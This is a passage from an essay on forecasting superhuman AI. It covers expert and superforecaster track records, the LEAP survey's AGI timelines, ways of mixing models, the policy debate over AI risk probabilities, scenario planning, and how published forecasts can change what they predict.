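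An event given a 2 per cent chance will occasionally happen even if the estimate was sound. It is harder to attribute to chance that both groups erred in the same direction on four questions, although the questions are related, since one burst of progress in language models would raise all the scores. The experts did better than the superforecasters, and gave the Olympiad outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped more here than general forecasting skill, contrary to what Wise found for the years before 1940.

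The METR researcher found within weeks that his own forecasts were too conservative, but AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred. Adjusting every expert estimate toward faster progress would therefore have made the tournament's forecasts more accurate and AI 2027's less accurate.

AI systems do not yet offer a way round the problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. When asked whether an advance would occur by a given date, the models did about as well as chance, and worse than a program that always answered "no". They also predicted dates that were too late, by between 5 and 36 months on average. But the sample included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Because it left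 out those delayed beyond that date, a forecaster who rightly allowed for delays would look too slow. The tournament did not have this flaw, because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers.

### What transfers to new kinds of minds

These records are a reason to date the arrival of superhuman AI by extending a measured quantity, where one exists, and to expect the date to be wrong by five or ten years even if the event happens. They are also a reason to distrust a stated confidence of 90 per cent from anyone whose forecasts have never been scored. A forecaster also has reason to write down in advance what would count as the event happening, because Good's definition can still be applied after sixty years, but nobody can say when "wide access" began.

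Past forecasts are much less help in predicting what such machines would do, because they were about devices and quantities. People designed the devices, understood how they worked and decided what to use them for. Even so, Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018. She concluded that most of the machines its contributors expected had been invented, but that most had had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". Kay mentions automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which shoppers did not want.

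Those forecasters shared the needs and habits of the shoppers whose behavior they were predicting, and could have asked them what they wanted. A forecaster of posthumans has neither advantage, so it would be optimistic to assume even the poor success rate of past forecasts about effects, but there is no better rate to use. Researchers could begin to build a relevant record by predicting how each new AI system will behave in unfamiliar situations before anyone tests it, and publishing both the correct and incorrect predictions. They would learn how well people can predict minds unlike their own, though only minds that people can still stop, copy and examine.

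## Deciding what to publish: probabilities, scenarios or silence

A forecaster who has an estimate, an error margin and some idea of how well similar forecasts have done still has to decide what to publish. They can give a probability, describe several futures without saying how likely each is, or publish nothing. The choice matters because people act on forecasts, sometimes in ways that change the outcome.

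### Mixing models

Suppose one model gives a 60 per cent chance that superhuman AI will exist by 2040, and a rival model gives 10 per cent. A forecaster who thinks that one of them is right, and finds them equally credible, should give

P = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35.

Each model's weight is the probability that the model is right. Someone who found the first model three times as credible as the second would use weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and get 47.5 per cent.

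The forecaster should publish the two models' figures, 60 and 10 per cent, along with the 35 per cent mixture. The separate figures show that finding out which model was right would move the forecast to 60 or 10 per cent, whereas it would change nothing if both models had given 35. Readers can also use them to update the forecast when news arrives. Suppose the first model gave an 80 per cent chance of some result in next year's tests and the second gave 20 per cent. If the result occurs, Bayes' rule raises the first model's weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and the forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50 per cent.

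Averaging the two models' forecasts works for probabilities but not for dates. If one model predicts arrival in about 2030 and the other in about 2080, the average is 2055, a year that may be unlikely under both models.

Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead. Odds of 3 to 2 and 1 to 9 give a mean of about 0.41 to 1, or 29 per cent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, there might be a nine in ten chance that the true risk is 0.1 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 30 per cent. The simple mean is 3.1 per cent, far from both. In the paper's online discussion, Bates defended the geometric mean as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the simple one. For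 a single decision the simple mean is usually the right number, because it gives the one in ten chance of a large risk its full weight. But only the spread of possible risks shows that nearly all the danger comes from one unlikely possibility, which research might rule out.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is right. A 20 per cent chance that both are wrong would widen the forecast to a range of 28 to 48 per cent, as the unknown routes to posthumans widened the forecast earlier.

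### A median and its conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains what those dates depend on.

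The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent in both groups. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance would reach one half in about 2057. These combined figures are approximate, because the product of two medians is not exactly the median of each expert's own product.

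The definition required AGI to be a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post instead describes AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the 90th-percentile professional is different from outperforming the best, so anyone who quotes the date should quote the full definition.

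Changing a question's wording can move the answer by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that an earlier survey had given 2061 for the question about tasks. They leave open whether researchers had learned something or were still placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, as forecasters have often done.

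An average can also shift because different people answered, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) warns. The institute can avoid this by comparing the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, it asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so they had changed their minds slightly.

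The median also hides disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts who disagree may be able to find out why by discussing their forecasts, but discussion is less likely to help if every expert is unsure.

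Even the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed its own numbers when *Introducing LEAP* at first presented panellists' answers as probabilities. The survey had asked them what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it slow would answer 25 per cent for "slow" while giving slow progress no chance. titotal pointed out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording.

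### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can justify to a sceptic. No past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI, so nobody can estimate its chance the way an insurer estimates a driver's risk, by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nor does anyone have a theory of technical progress and government as reliable as the physics that astronomers combine with counts of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per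 cent.

We can usually compare forecasters by their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this won't work for very unlikely events. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better one had the higher score under a common scoring rule. This overstates the difficulty, because a judge could give both forecasters the same events. Luck would then affect both scores alike, and by a rough calculation about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. But no one has a record like that for catastrophes, so their objection still holds.

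Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, and do not want forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to include its method and evidence, and they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. She also defended probabilities because people can revise them as evidence arrives. Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent on 15 December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, that question had a clear answer within weeks, and troop movements gave forecasters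 new evidence every few days.

Hickman's other example helps her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1 per cent chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in a hundred thousand, ten times the stated total. We could not have found the contradiction if the person had used only words.

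People can still misunderstand each other when they use numbers, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They would have used "optimist" for a probability about a thousand times lower.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. This objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to base a law on one survey's median, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

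It often helps to start with the decision. In a comment on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one researcher proposed first working out how high the risk would have to be to change what people do. If a precaution would certainly prevent a loss and costs 5 per cent as much as the loss, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5 per cent. Someone unsure whether the risk is 10 or 60 per cent can take it without deciding which figure is right. But if the precaution costs 40 per cent as much as the loss, it is worth taking only if the higher figure is right.

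### Planning for several futures

Vinge had once used a hardware trend to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In slides for a later talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) advised, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and warned against any single grand projection. He recommended working out a variety of credible futures, watching for signs of each, and perhaps preventing some of them.

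He offered four scenarios. In the first, a failure common to nearly all computer chips ends computing. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their time maintaining old software. The third is the singularity. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He also listed signs that would suggest the second scenario was arriving, such as the failure of enormous software projects.

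Vinge still used extrapolation. He built the first three futures by asking whether exponential growth in hardware would collapse, level off or continue. He also made a rough probability judgement when he called the singularity the most likely future apart from the disasters. His advice makes most sense as a warning against relying on one extension of a trend when the same data allow several.

Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND developed planning of this kind into a method called robust decision making, which they described in a 2003 book. The planner lists some possible plans and uses a computer to estimate how each would turn out under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, each representing a possible future. The planner then calculates each plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Next, the planner looks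 for a plan with tolerable regret in almost every future, finds the futures in which it still does badly, and tries to improve it.

This invented example has only three futures. The figures are losses, including the cost of the plan, so lower is better.

| Plan | Superhuman AI by 2040 | Later this century | Not this century | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 100 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
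| Crash safety programme | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Small agency that can grow | 45 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

The small agency is the best plan in only one of the futures, but it is close to the best in the others. Probabilities can show when another plan would be better. The crash programme has a lower expected loss than the agency only if the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is above 57 per cent. Waiting is better than the agency only if the chance of no superhuman AI this century is above 75 per cent. The median expert's answers in the 2026 survey imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 and about the same chance of no AGI this century. AGI is not quite the same as superhuman AI, but even if both figures were doubled, the agency would still be the best choice. A forecast that is too rough to give a useful date can therefore still be good enough for choosing a plan.

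### A thousand years in ten scenarios

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used scenarios to look much further ahead. They study how astronomers might detect alien technology, and wanted examples of what a technological planet could look like. Astronomers had often relied on a projection by Nikolai Kardashev, who calculated in 1964 that energy use growing by 1 per cent a year would equal the Sun's output in 3,200 years. He saw no reason why growth should slow much.

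Haqq-Misra and colleagues began with categories instead of a growth rate. They described society by whether resources are scarce, whether one, few, all or none rule, and whether its structure is hierarchical or spread out, which gives 16 combinations. They rejected 8 of the 20 possible pairs of features as inconsistent, such as rule by one person in a society without a hierarchy, and this left three combinations. They did the same with five features of technology, which reduced 360 combinations to 11. In some of these, fully autonomous machines deal with the world without people, and most technology has left the Earth. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, but the researchers found errors in them and made the final decisions themselves.

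Combining the two sets gave ten scenarios. Four continue to grow, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one alternates between growth and collapse. Only one has growth fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion. Kardashev's picture is therefore one possibility among many, which is easy to forget when looking at a single curve.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues give no probabilities, so the appearance of rapid growth in one of their ten scenarios does not mean it has a one in ten chance. The number of scenarios depends on how they drew the categories, and they left out human extinction because they were interested in technology that people still use. The result also depends heavily on their judgements of consistency. They ruled out every combination in which nobody rules, but they judged what fits together from the societies they know, and posthumans might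 organise themselves differently.

Without probabilities, a reader can't tell which scenarios deserve most of a limited budget, and nobody can score the forecaster afterwards. Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that, in the coming year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. They asked another group about the break in relations alone. The first group gave higher figures, though both events together cannot be more likely than one of them. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of being entirely right.

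The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson suggests looking for what many futures have in common. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, he praises Asimov's 1964 essay for recognising that population growth would dominate the next fifty years. He thinks only slightly more than half of the essay's specific predictions came true. A planner can prepare for a feature that most scenarios share without knowing which scenario will happen.

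### The case for saying nothing

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about the effects of nanotechnology on society, thought predictability was irrelevant to preparing for the future. They wrote that preparation "obviously does not require accurate prediction". In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they call for a foundation of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and resilient institutions that can respond in time.

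Bostrom replied that each of these relies on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present helps only if it gives some indication of what comes next. Someone who builds a resilient institution has to predict which kind will hold up. He agreed that flexible plans are often a good idea, but added that we might be walking towards traps that only foresight would let us avoid.

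Bostrom is right that planners can't do without prediction, but the predictions in his examples are very general. A town that sets up a fire brigade predicts that there will be fires, without predicting where or when. Crow and Sarewitz could accept this and still say that nobody needs a date for superintelligence. Their approach has a more serious weakness when the first mistake might be irreversible. Fire brigades improved because towns survived their fires and learned from them, but if people lost control of a superintelligence, they might have no chance to apply what they learned.

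Total silence also conflicts with any attempt to influence the outcome. As Bostrom pointed out in 1998, such attempts make sense only if people can foresee some of the effects. Governments that fund AI safety research, or decide not to, already rely on some view of what would happen otherwise. If forecasters keep quiet, those views remain unstated and nobody can check them.

A forecaster can publish some predictions and withhold others. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide. Bostrom thinks it may be easier to foresee these capabilities than how people will use them. Someone who accepts the conjecture could publish a list of likely capabilities and explicitly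 decline to predict when they will arrive or what people will do with them. If the forecast simply omitted these questions, readers might assume that nothing will change.

### When "if" becomes "then"

Even a careful conditional forecast can mislead once people start discussing its consequences. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised debates about using nanotechnology to remove human limitations. Someone says that *if* a technology proves possible, certain consequences will follow. The discussion moves on to those consequences, which seem to require action, and people forget that the technology may never exist. *Against nanoethics* quotes his complaint that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures".

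In a later paper with Arie Rip, which the philosopher Armin Grunwald quotes, Nordmann gave the example of ethicists discussing devices that read people's thoughts while neglecting more important gradual changes already under way.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, called the issue of speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists should focus on doing what is most valuable, rather than on current problems or the most likely ones. An unlikely future can deserve attention if a great deal depends on it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may wrongly limit speculative work.

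Roache is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore something. But to compare an unlikely future with a present problem, we need some idea of how unlikely it is and how much we can do about it now. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that uploads will be possible by 2060 and, if they are, a 90 per cent chance that wages will collapse. The chance of a collapse by this route is 4.5 per cent. Nordmann's complaint is fair against anyone who discusses the 90 per cent and leaves out the 5 per cent. A forecaster can avoid this by stating the combined figure next to the conditional one.

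### Roden's dilemma

Roden doubts that anyone could weigh the value of a posthuman future in this way. His example is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for conscious minds to follow and grind up inhabited planets for material. Stross can decide that his invented world is dreadful, but someone facing real posthumans might be no better at judging their lives than a chimpanzee is at judging ours.

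This leads to what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. People whose technology might produce posthumans seem to have a duty to consider whether the result would be good, but they may be unable to. Leaving posthumans out of their plans would be irresponsible when so much is at stake.

Roden's solution relies on his view that people might understand posthumans after they appear. He argues that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we also have an interest in helping to create them, or in becoming posthuman ourselves, where this would make them easier to understand.

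One objection comes from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those whose activity might cause widespread harm. If, as Roden argues, the important features of posthumans will emerge only as people create them, nobody can show beforehand that they will be safe. Roden answers that a principle strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would also forbid giving up technologies, which also has uncertain effects. A more reasonable version would require some evidence of danger. But he thinks this evidence will appear only when people are close to creating posthumans, so they have to get that far to find it.

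The answer succeeds against the strictest version of the principle, but it does not justify creating posthumans. At most, it supports research that stops once the danger becomes visible. An interest in knowing whether a wild mushroom is poisonous does not give us an interest in eating it. And people who became posthuman to judge the result might judge it by values that the change had given them.

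The dilemma is less severe for someone who only has to publish a forecast. They can describe the developments that would suggest posthumans were near, such as machines that maintain and copy themselves without human suppliers, and say that they cannot tell whether the result would be good.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can make it false. If a government reads that a disaster has a 60 per cent chance and acts to prevent it, the chance may fall to 30 per cent. The forecaster will then look wrong even though the warning worked.

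Sometimes a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose that publishing a probability p changes the true probability to

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose that publishing a figure of 60 per cent would make the true probability 30 per cent, but publishing 40 per cent would make it 40 per cent. The 40 per cent forecast would then remain correct after people had read it. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that pollsters can always find such a figure for an election if voters' reactions change smoothly with the published forecast. If reactions are abrupt, such a figure may not exist. For example, suppose a government will ban a technology if the published risk is 30 per cent or more, and the ban would cut the risk from 50 to 5 per cent. No published figure can be correct, because any figure below 30 leaves the risk at 50 and any higher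 figure, or 30 itself, reduces it to 5.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional figures: 50 per cent without a ban and 5 per cent with one. The government's decision won't make either figure false, and the government needs both to decide. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that such conditional forecasts are harder to make for AI than for asteroids. We can calculate where an asteroid will go if nobody interferes, but AI does not exist without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. A forecast that assumes no safety work therefore doesn't describe a realistic future. A forecaster can instead use a less tidy baseline, such as the laws and spending levels on the day of publication.

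Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. From the 1990s, chip makers used Moore's law to draw up the industry's shared plans, so the trend forecasters were extending was partly a target engineers were trying to meet. A prediction of superhuman AI within five years may similarly attract investment that speeds up its development.

A published number can also influence other forecasters. The 2022 tournament rewarded some forecasts according to how well people predicted one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that forecasters in a similar tournament could now start from its published median estimates. Their answers would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything, and readers might mistake the agreement for evidence.

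### A forecast before and after correction

This forecast is invented, though it uses a real date from the 2026 survey:

> Experts expect AGI in 2050. It will then design successors whose values we cannot imagine. There is a 35 per cent chance that they will push humans aside, so governments must stop AI research now.

| Original words | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts expect AGI in 2050" | Omits the condition, the spread and the definition | Give all of them, with the date of the survey |
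| "It will then design successors" | Turns a possibility into a fact | State it as a condition |
| "whose values we cannot imagine" | Presents a lack of evidence as a finding | Say that the forecast does not cover values |
| "a 35 per cent chance" | Hides a disagreement between two models and gives no period | Give both figures and a period |
| "push humans aside" | Nobody could say whether it had happened | Name something that people could check |
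| "governments must stop AI research now" | Gives no reason why 35 per cent is high enough, and no baseline | State the threshold and the policies assumed |

In the corrected version, the two models and the costs are also invented:

> In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that this happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. If AGI systems then design their own successors and governments keep the laws of October 2026, one of our models gives a 60 per cent chance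 that, within ten years, no government or company will be able to shut down the systems that run most of the world's data centres. Our other model gives 10 per cent. We find the two equally credible, so we forecast 35 per cent, though neither has a track record. We make no prediction about what the successors would value. By our estimate of the costs, an inspection agency would be justified whichever model is right. Stopping AI research would be justified only if the risk were above 40 per cent, so we do not recommend it on this evidence. We will review the forecast in October 2027.

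Few newspapers would print all of this, and even a forecaster's own summary can leave out too much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticises the institute's blog post about an earlier survey for omitting the full report's nuance. The forecaster should therefore also write the short version and keep the most important condition in it. The short version of the first paragraph could be "One panel's median answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050."
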